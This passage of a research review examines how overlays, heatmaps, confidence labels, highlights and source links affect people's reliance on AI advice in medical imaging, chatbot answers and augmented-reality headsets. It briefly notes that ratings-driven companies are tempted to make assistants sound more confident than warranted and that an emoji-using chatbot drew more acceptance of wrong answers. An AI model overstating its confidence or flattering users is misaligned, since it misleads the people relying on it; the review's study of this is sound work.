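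| | Box | Example for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

When the advice was right, physicians did clearly better with a box than with an example. For instance, 64% of those with a box correctly diagnosed a broken rib, compared with 46% of those with an example. A small fracture is hard to find, and the box shows where it is. When the advice was wrong, physicians did badly with either, with no significant difference between them. By a rough calculation, the results for wrong advice are compatible with accuracy being anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 6 points higher with the box than with the example.

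The researchers nevertheless warn that boxes could increase over-reliance. They calculated "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification, from how closely and how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. But a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so the higher score could reflect faster checking rather than less checking. The physicians rated the advice as about equally useful with either explanation, which suggests that they didn't notice how the presentation affected them.

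Heatmaps had a more encouraging effect in an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI recommendations, and then with both recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one. When they decided first and saw the advice afterwards, they wrongly changed their minds in 33.9% of cases without a heatmap and 17.2% with one.

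The heatmaps always came last, so practice may again explain some of the improvement. The AI model also generated the heatmaps before the researchers added errors to its recommendations, so a heatmap that reflected the model's original, often correct, reading could have exposed the altered recommendation. When a real AI system makes a mistake, its heatmap will often contain the same mistake.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations of varying quality for AI advice on chest X-rays. Explanations helped if they were accurate when the advice was right and inaccurate when it was wrong. An accurate explanation of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. Written explanations led to over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it, which suggests that advice isn't always more persuasive on the image than in words. But heatmaps don't reliably help, as the evidence on them in *Which explainable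 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is mixed.

These comparisons show that a box or heatmap can help doctors work faster or more accurately when the AI's advice is right. They don't show that doctors accept wrong advice more readily because it is marked on the image, but most of the comparisons included too few cases with wrong advice to rule this out.

### Boxes on live video

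Colonoscopy is closer to using a headset because the view moves and the doctor has to steer. The doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for polyps, small growths that can become cancerous, and AI software draws a box on the video when it detects one. But the doctor is still looking at a screen, as in the experiments with surgical overlays.

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy watched 29 video clips, once with polyp-detection software and once without. The software detected polyps faster than people did, but the boxes it drew didn't make people react any faster. With the boxes, people misread normal tissue more often and moved their eyes less.

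Endoscopists who move their eyes less could miss polyps near the edge of the picture. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* tested using an eye tracker to direct 18 endoscopists' attention to the outer parts of the screen. The endoscopists found adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without it. The examinations took about as long either way. The endoscopists knew when they had guidance, so they may also have tried harder.

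Troya and colleagues mention loss of skill as a possible consequence of using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report some evidence of this from four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times and wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

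### Do the marks still help overall?

In clinical trials, AI marks usually help doctors find more lesions. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a combined analysis of 28 randomised colonoscopy trials with 23,861 patients, in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 20% more patients and missed 55% fewer adenomas. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny, and doctors also removed more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. The benefit may be smaller in routine care. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* cites a more recent analysis that included real-world results and found no improvement in adenoma detection.

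Gommers describes similar gains in breast screening. In a randomised Swedish trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose by 17% and false alarms fell by 32%. But in both cases the AI also determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, so the marks may not explain all of the gains.

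Doctors can also defer to AI too little. In Gommers's eye-tracking experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists using it, so some of them would have done better by overruling it less often.

### From the reading room to the headset

People search less where the AI has marked nothing, in both artificial images and real mammograms, and they probably do the same with headsets. The problem could be worse with headsets than in Gommers's experiments, where half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of participants found to have it in Dutch screening. People miss rare things more often, and hazards on a building site are rare. Someone walking past a hazard also can't go back over the view as a radiologist can. But Warden's headset experiment found no clear sign that cues made people miss more of the rare, important objects, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

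The results for inexperienced doctors are probably the better guide to how people wearing consumer glasses will respond to AI marks. Someone who asks which fuse to replace usually doesn't know, so they may be unable to tell whether the glasses have marked the right one, even if they look carefully.

Bernstein and colleagues' result about keeping records could matter for headsets at work. If an employer's system logs every instruction and every time a technician ignores one, the technician may follow a doubtful arrow because following it is easier to defend later. Customers using their own glasses would have less reason to worry about defending their choices.

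The experiments with fixed images also don't measure how the user affects the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because the angle, pressure and focus changed the image it received. On average, using the AI didn't improve the operators' decisions about who needed a biopsy. What a headset's camera captures also depends on where the wearer looks, so someone who glances at a label from a bad angle may get a wrong answer and have a poor view of the evidence against it.

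## Do confidence marks, highlights and source links help people judge AI text?

A box on an X-ray at least shows the radiologist where to look. But if someone asks their glasses when the town hall across the street was built and the lens shows "1887", they probably can't tell from the building whether that is right. The assistant can mark its words to show how likely they are to be true or where they came from. In experiments so far, such marks often changed how readily people accepted an answer but seldom made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

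Researchers call a mark meant to help people judge whether an answer is true a factuality indicator. For the town hall, the assistant could add:

- a confidence score for the whole answer, such as "85% confident" or "low confidence"
- a highlight on the least certain words or claims, such as red shading behind "1887"
- a source link, perhaps to the town's website
- an explanation, such as "the brickwork is typical of the 1880s"

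### Where the uncertainty figures come from

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so the simplest measure of uncertainty is how unlikely each word was. A word given a probability of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.3. But an unlikely word can be part of a true statement. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. Scoring each word separately makes "physicist" look somewhat doubtful too, only because other words could easily have appeared in its place.

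Developers can also prompt a model to rate its own confidence, but these ratings tend to be too high. When Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to judge whether its own claims were true, it labeled 93.8% of them "True".

A third method is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues had the model write one main answer and 20 more varied ones. A second model then split the main answer into claims and compared each claim with the 20 others. If *s* of them support a claim and *c* contradict it, then

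uncertainty = *c* / (*s* + *c*).

Answers that don't mention the claim don't count. If 12 of the 20 mention the year of the prize and 9 of those give a different year, the uncertainty is 9/12, or 75%.

Writing 20 extra answers for every question is slow, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict this figure from the model's internal activity as it writes a single answer. The add-on ranked a claim that the extra answers mostly contradicted as more uncertain than one they mostly supported 94% of the time. Ranking by word probabilities gave the same order 60% of the time, and ranking by the model's stated confidence 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

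All three methods can miss confident errors. A model that has learned the wrong date may give it a high probability, state it confidently and repeat it in all 20 answers, so the uncertainty is zero. People checked 2,000 of the claims by hand and found that 5.8% of those in the group with the least disagreement were wrong. The method also raises false alarms, since 22.3% of the claims with high uncertainty were correct. Zhang and colleagues tested fairly small open models, so these percentages may not apply to the leading assistants.

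### Words, reasoning steps or whole answers?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed confidence marks should be. Their 192 participants lived in the US, nearly all had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini's answers, of which four were right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

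One group of 48 saw no uncertainty marks. A second saw a red bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw uncertain words in the answer shaded red and could point at any word to see its exact uncertainty figure.

| Marks | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
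|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 23.4% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 18.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 11.4% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the share of wrong answers accepted without marks is 47.2%, but 51.7% fits the overall results better.)

Only the word marks significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, raising agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. With these marks, people accepted about six percentage points more of both the right answers and the wrong ones, so under-reliance fell about as much as over-reliance rose. Accuracy and the time people took did not differ significantly between the four groups.

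The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. They opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. That is worrying because the scores in the diagram came from the same kind of model as the answer. Reading the diagram may also have taken time that people would otherwise have spent on links.

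The whole-answer score made people less confident in their own final answers, but it had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the AI or opened links.

The shading used word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's stated confidence, so the three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The experiment compares three realistic designs, but it can't show whether marking words would still raise agreement if the marks came from a better method.

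An earlier experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues had nearly the opposite result. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) add in *PaperTrail* that such interventions often take people extra time. It is unclear why highlights made people more accepting in one experiment and more sceptical in the other. Designers want highlights to make people reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones, but they did not do this in either experiment.

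### When the confidence score is wrong

Confidence scores can help a lot if they are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI system, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for ten puzzles and wrong for ten.

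The confidence label fitted the advice in eight puzzles, where right advice was marked high confidence or wrong advice was marked low. The reverse was true in seven puzzles, and the remaining five had medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

A real assistant's confidence scores would probably add less than the 20 points gained here. Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but those labels were never wrong, whereas a system that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong one time in five when its confidence is 80%. Some of the gain also came from the advice itself, which was right half the time, while people in a pilot study had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles alone. No group received the advice without labels, so the experiment can't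 separate the effect of the advice from that of the labels. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points could be due to the puzzles.

Confidence labels that didn't match the accuracy of the advice made people more likely to reject right advice and to accept wrong advice. When people first answered wrongly and then received right advice, they usually switched to the right answer if the label was "high", but usually ended up wrong if it was "low". When they first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, they abandoned their answer more often if the label was "high" than if it was "low", although most people kept their answer even with a "high" label. People probably got most puzzles wrong at first, so the mismatched labels may have done more harm by discouraging them from taking right advice than by persuading them to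 take wrong advice.

Participants rated the advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than with low confidence (1.87). A company that judges its assistant by user ratings would therefore be tempted to make it sound more confident than it should.

Even modest miscalibration can make AI advice less helpful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 126 people with an AI system that recognised cities in photographs and was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice with accurate scores raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 points for overconfident scores and 6.5 for underconfident ones. Only 26% of the people shown overconfident scores and 29% of those shown underconfident scores noticed the miscalibration.

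Telling people that the confidence scores were miscalibrated was not enough to solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration, and people followed less of the overconfident system's wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so they did no better overall.

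### What does "high confidence" mean to people?

Warren and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is much larger than the others. Four of its six authors worked at Meta at the time. The researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 US adults and then ran an experiment with 5,151 more.

Each participant in the experiment saw one phone screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

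Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a drug at five times the correct dose. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. Whether the indicator showed high or low confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

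The type of indicator made little difference to trust. Percentages led to slightly less trust than simple labels or source icons, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Their trust rose by about half a point on average if it was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong.

The experiment does not show whether factuality indicators reduce over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants rated the chatbot but made no decision based on its answer, and they couldn't open the sources in the screenshot. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so paying attention to the indicator could not make anyone more accurate. They also did not report whether any indicator saved time.

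The interviews help explain why confidence scores are hard to use. Some people thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and that they therefore wouldn't need to check for themselves. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. If people think "85%" means that an important answer has already been checked, they lose the reason to check it that a 15% chance of error would give them.

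### Do explanations and sources work better?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. These results make sense because a model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, whereas a source gives the reader something to compare with the answer. Warren and colleagues report that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

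Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who had no other way to check the AI's answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Half of the AI's answers were right. People judged 57.3% of the answers to be right when they saw only the solution, and 66.0% when they also saw an explanation supporting it.

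The paper's abstract says that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. But the increase was larger for right answers, where acceptance rose from about 61% to 75%, than for wrong ones, where it rose from about 54% to 57 or 58%. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer seemed to help people tell right from wrong better still, with about 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones accepted. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The results also contradict the paper's statement that explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

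Source links help only if people open them, and many people don't. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong. Participants could check the answers with a web search button or any other source, but people still accepted wrong answers. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, and the chatbot's source links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages.

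Whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. A friendlier chatbot that used emojis and emotional language also led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

People who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who did more ordinary web searches were not. Web search would probably help more with typical questions, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose ones with conflicting search results, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one they found. For example, a search for the man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths might turn up the mosquito, while the intended answer was a tigress. People also chose which sources to use, so those who consulted a second AI system may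 have been more careful in other ways.

Detailed sourcing can also make people trust AI text less without changing how much they edit it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that split AI answers into claims and showed which ones the source documents supported. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the tool but changed about as much of its text with either version. Some found the extra information cluttered, and time was short.

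Chatbot answers often mention sources without linking to them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real chatbot conversations and found that 31.9% of relevant replies contained phrases appealing to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because some links may have disappeared when people exported or shared their conversations. Spoken answers from glasses could easily have the same problem, because a phrase like "according to the official notice" sounds authoritative but doesn't give the wearer a source to open.

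### Does unmarked text look checked?

If an assistant highlights its doubtful claims, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' results, 18.6% of the claims that people had checked by hand were wrong. After removing the 20% of claims that the add-on rated most uncertain, 10.5% of the remaining claims were wrong, which gives a rough estimate of how often unhighlighted claims would be wrong.

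Suppose an assistant highlights that top 20%. Of every 1,000 claims, 186 are wrong, with 102 of the errors among the 200 highlighted claims and 84 among the 800 unmarked ones. A reader who checks every highlighted claim and no others would miss about 45% of the errors. It is reasonable to trust unmarked text somewhat more, since its error rate is lower than the overall rate, but it is a mistake to treat it as checked.

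None of the experiments described here measured whether people make this mistake. At least some users may think this way, since one interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, but they were talking about a confidence label rather than unmarked text. Villavicencio and colleagues' result for word marks is also consistent with people making this mistake. They suggest that the marks gave people "local reassurance", which might happen if most of an answer is unshaded and looks safe. But they did not report whether the errors people accepted were in shaded or unshaded words, and the marks could have raised agreement in some other way.

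Highlighting some claims in an AI answer could make readers too trusting of the unmarked ones. This is plausible because, in some experiments, radiologists were more likely to miss a cancer when they used an AI that had left it unmarked than when they used no AI. Researchers could test this for text by putting the same unmarked error into two versions of an answer, one with highlights on other claims and one with none. If people accept the error more often in the version with highlights, the absence of a mark is misleading them.

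### What would fit on a lens?

All of these experiments used ordinary screens or pictures of them, so we can only infer what they mean for glasses. A diagram of reasoning steps would be hard to read in a small window such as the one in Meta's glasses, and would cover part of the scene. Shaded words take up no extra space, but different strengths of red would be hard to distinguish against a changing background. People in Pascale and colleagues' experiment missed most of the faint changes on Google Glass. Wearers also have no mouse to point at a word and see its exact score.

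A short label such as "low confidence" would fit easily on a head-worn overlay. One label can't show which claim in a long answer is doubtful, but an answer written for a glance often contains only one claim, such as "built in 1887". In that case, a label for the whole answer is as specific as a highlight. Fregosi and colleagues' results suggest that such a label could affect what people accept, for better or worse depending on how accurate the label is.

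A full source page is better read on a phone, but the wearer would have to be willing to take the phone out. A one-line quotation from the source might fit on the lens. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. The wearer would still have to trust that the assistant had copied the line accurately and chosen a good source.

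Glasses without a display could express uncertainty in the spoken answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which written answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. If the wording has the same effect in speech, wearers could be warned before they hear the answer, without taking their eyes off the road.

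## Do people defer more to AI advice shown in the scene than to advice on a map?

When students searched a room for brick objects, a wrong arrow and a wrong minimap misled them about equally often. They could check either cue by looking at the object it indicated. Someone choosing an exit from a smoky building can't do that if the exits are out of sight, and has to judge the AI's suggestion from what the display shows about them. The display therefore affects both how the advice looks and how easy it is to check.

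*Can AR-Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision Making?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower-stakes test, in which people looked for the quickest cup of coffee. They accepted about twice as many wrong AI suggestions when the information appeared in the scene as when it appeared on a map. But the in-scene view was also much harder to use without AI, which could explain much of the difference.

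### Four coffee machines and twenty seconds

The 32 participants were aged 18 to 28, and most had never been in the building, which had two floors about 80 metres across. Wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset, they had 20 seconds to choose one of four virtual coffee machines in different parts of it. The best machine was the one that would give them coffee soonest. Liu and colleagues told them to assume a walking speed of one metre per second and a wait of 15 seconds for each person in the queue, so

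time in seconds = walking distance in metres + 15 × people in the queue.

A machine 30 metres away with two people waiting takes 60 seconds, while one 50 metres away with no queue takes 50. Someone who overlooks one of the two people will think the nearer machine takes 45 seconds and choose it. Every trial had one best machine, two middling ones and one worst, with times at least 10 seconds apart.

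The in-scene view was a life-size 3D model of the building, lined up with the real one so that people seemed to see through the walls. Cubes showed the actual directions of the machines, with human figures queuing at them. The map showed each floor from above, with symbols for the people in the queues. The headset displayed both views, so the experiment doesn't compare a headset with a phone or monitor.

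Each participant did 16 trials with each view, eight without AI and eight with an AI suggestion that highlighted one machine but gave no reason. Liu and colleagues scripted the suggestions so that in each block of eight trials, the AI picked the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once. Participants didn't know how accurate the AI was and got no feedback during the main trials, but they earned 20 cents each time they chose the best machine.

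Choosing the best machine scored 1, a middling one 0.5 and the worst 0. The AI averaged (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75, and random choices would average 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore call the AI 75% accurate, although it named the best machine only 62.5% of the time.

Accepting a suggestion of a middling machine or the worst one counted as over-reliance. Under-reliance mostly meant rejecting the best machine when it was suggested, but it also included swapping a suggested middling machine for the worst one.

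Liu and colleagues expected the in-scene view to improve reliance. With a map, people have to work out where each machine is in the real building, and under time pressure this might leave them too little mental capacity to question the AI. The in-scene view removes that step, so the researchers also expected people to choose more accurately and quickly with it.

### The map did better

All three predictions failed.

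| | Map | In-scene view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Over-reliance (trials per block) | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Under-reliance (trials per block) | 0.84 | 1.63 |

Three suggestions in each block were wrong, so people accepted roughly 24% of the wrong ones with the map and 47% in the scene. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because Liu and colleagues dropped trials in which people ran out of time. This removed 19 of the 256 in-scene trials with AI but only 8 of the 256 map trials.

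People felt about equally confident in all four conditions, even though they scored much lower in the scene, so they could not tell from their confidence that they needed to be more careful there.

Without AI, people took about 2 seconds longer in the scene than with the map, partly because they had to turn around to find all the machines. With AI, the gap shrank to about 0.9 seconds. Liu and colleagues then subtracted the time people spent finding the first two machines in the scene. After this adjustment, people with AI chose 0.85 seconds faster in the scene than with the map, while there was no significant difference without AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that people thought less carefully in the scene once they had a suggestion. The subtraction can also remove some of the time people spent deciding, because they can judge one machine while looking for the next, but this is true of the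 trials without AI as well.

The interviews fit this. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they preferred to choose first and then consult the AI, for example "to double-check". When the advice appeared in the scene, many started from the AI's choice and compared other machines with it. Liu and colleagues didn't track where people looked, so the evidence for these habits comes from what participants remembered afterwards.

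Participants also described why the in-scene view was hard to use. Human figures hid one another, which made queues difficult to count, and a machine behind a wall could look close even if the route to it was long. Liu and colleagues had placed all four machines at the same straight-line distance, so that distance didn't help participants choose. In ordinary buildings, the machine closest in a straight line is often the quickest to reach, so this illusion would probably do less harm.

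### More deference or worse judgement?

Under-reliance rose from 0.84 to 1.63 trials per block when advice was shown in the scene, slightly more than over-reliance did, though Liu and colleagues attribute the worse reliance mainly to over-reliance. If the in-scene view had only made the AI more persuasive, people would have accepted more of its suggestions, both right and wrong, and under-reliance would have fallen.

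Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in an experiment on ordinary screens, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half saw only the system's overall verdict. The other half also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications.

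The extra verdicts made people accept more right advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) and more wrong advice (64.2% instead of 58.1%). This happened only when the two verdicts agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. In the coffee experiment, by contrast, people were worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, accepting more of the wrong ones and rejecting more of the right ones.

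By a rough count, participants agreed with the AI in about 4.8 of the eight trials when its advice appeared in the scene (5 − 1.63 + 1.41) and 4.9 when it appeared on a map (5 − 0.84 + 0.72). These counts include some choices people would have made anyway, so they don't establish whether people deferred equally. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

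*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which had at least some conditions where people were asked for an answer before they saw the advice. By contrast, people in the coffee experiment could see the suggestion while they were deciding.

The trials without AI offer a rough substitute. Suppose someone ignores the AI and picks the best machine in a fraction *b* of trials. By coincidence, they will agree with 5*b* of the five right suggestions and, on average, with 1 − *b* of the three wrong ones. (Two wrong suggestions name a middling machine and one names the worst, so the chances of a match add up to the share of trials in which the person picks a middling or worst machine.) Their total agreement is then

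5*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 4*b*.

The median scores don't determine *b* exactly, because 0.66 could come from many middling choices or from fewer worst ones. With advice shown in the scene, *b* could be anywhere from 32% to 66%, and with advice on the map, from 76% to 88%.

| Trials per block of eight | Map | In-scene view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if people ignored the AI | 4.0–4.5 | 2.3–3.6 |
| Actual agreement (approximate) | 4.9 | 4.8 |
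| Wrong suggestions matched if people ignored the AI | 0.1–0.2 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Wrong suggestions actually accepted | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The AI seems to have increased agreement by more than one trial per block when its advice appeared in the scene and by less than one when it appeared on the map, so people deferred more in the scene. But part of the difference in over-reliance comes from mistakes they would have made without the AI. The estimate is crude because it treats medians as averages and ignores the dropped trials.

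People and AI systems often find the same cases misleading, so people can often agree with wrong AI advice by coincidence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with the AI 53% of the time.

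### Was it a mistake to lean on the AI?

Relying on the AI in the scene was partly reasonable. The typical participant scored 0.66 on the in-scene task without AI and 0.70 with it, but would have scored 0.75 by accepting every suggestion. With the map, accepting every suggestion would have lowered the typical score from 0.88 to 0.75. Participants couldn't know this, because nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, but they knew they were finding the in-scene task hard.

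Guo and colleagues discuss the same puzzle in other experiments. If people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet most of their visible errors can come from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues resolve this by splitting the lost score into two parts. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and "discrimination loss" comes from following it in the wrong cases.

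In a reanalysed experiment, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the lost score was discrimination loss. The coffee experiment may well be similar, though measuring the two losses would require people's own answers on the same trials.

If designers had warned people to follow the in-scene AI less, their scores might well have fallen, because the AI scored 0.75 and people's own judgement scored 0.66. People needed a better way to tell which suggestions were wrong.

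### Harder to check or more persuasive?

People may have deferred more to the in-scene suggestions because the view made them harder to check, or because they looked like part of the building and so were more persuasive. Participants gave reasons of both kinds. Some struggled with distances and queues or were unfamiliar with the view, while others said the suggestions' realistic appearance made them trust the AI more.

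The scores without AI are strong evidence that checking was harder in the scene, and people tend to turn to AI when a task is hard. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants were more likely to use AI on tasks they found difficult and on tasks they thought would take more effort to do alone. This was a correlation, and it was about whether people used AI at all, not whether they accepted wrong advice. Liu and colleagues cite a closer parallel, a 2024 study by Sunwoo Ha and colleagues in which people exploring data were more inclined to accept suggestions on a harder task, even though those suggestions were less accurate.

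Research on military displays for the US Navy suggests why distances were a problem. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) found that people were surprisingly bad at judging precise distances in realistic 3D views. Beyond arm's length, people increasingly underestimate how far away things are, and they don't notice the error because they rarely get feedback on it. The Navy research used pictures on screens, so the errors may differ in a headset that gives each eye its own image.

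Smallman and St. John's research also provides some support for persuasiveness. Users preferred realistic 3D icons of ships and aircraft and expected to do better with them, but they identified plain military symbols more accurately. The researchers call this misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism", which would explain why people in the coffee experiment were just as confident with the view they did worse with. But they were equally confident without AI, so this would be faith in the view rather than in the AI's suggestions.

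Some people expect to trust an AI more if it appears in their surroundings. One person interviewed for *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions with virtual bodies, said that a human-sized one "will help me trust the AI partner more". Another said that a wrong direction might make them trip over a dumbbell at home, but could send them down a flight of stairs in a park. These opinions are about companions with bodies, so they may not apply to something much less like a person, such as a highlighted coffee machine.

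An experiment on pictures of bacteria gives a reason to doubt that people defer more to advice shown in the scene. In *Visualizing pathogens*, Skulmowski and Rey (2020) showed 50 people bacteria drawn either realistically or as cartoons, with facts about the symptoms the bacteria cause. Realism made the pictures more credible but not the facts beside them. If the same applies to overlays, a wearer could believe that a coffee machine is where the overlay shows it without being more inclined to believe the AI's claim that it is the quickest. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the credibility of the facts. The picture and the claim are also harder to separate when the AI makes its claim by highlighting the machine itself.

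The better-supported explanation is that checking was harder. This accounts for the rise in both kinds of error and fits the brick results, where people had the same object to inspect whether they saw the arrow or the minimap. The realistic marks may have added to the effect, but the coffee experiment did not measure their contribution separately.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate the explanations by varying how easy the suggestions are to check and how they look. Both views could show each machine's walking distance and queue length as numbers, which would make checking about equally easy. Liu and colleagues propose comparing human figures with number labels. With numbers in both views, people without AI should score about the same in each, and researchers would need to confirm this before going further.

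Researchers could also vary how the in-scene view shows the AI's suggestion. In some trials, the suggested machine would glow in its place behind the wall. In others, all the machines would look alike, and a line of plain text would name the AI's choice.

If people over-relied more because the advice was harder to check, showing the numbers should remove most of the extra over-reliance. If realistic marks are persuasive, people should accept more suggestions, both right and wrong, when the machine glows, even with the numbers in view. If both are true, the experiment would show how much each matters.

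Asking people to choose before they see the AI's suggestion would show which choices it changed. But this is a form of cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept advice), and it would impose the habit that most participants already had with the map. Collecting unaided answers from a separate group facing the same arrangements of machines would be safer.

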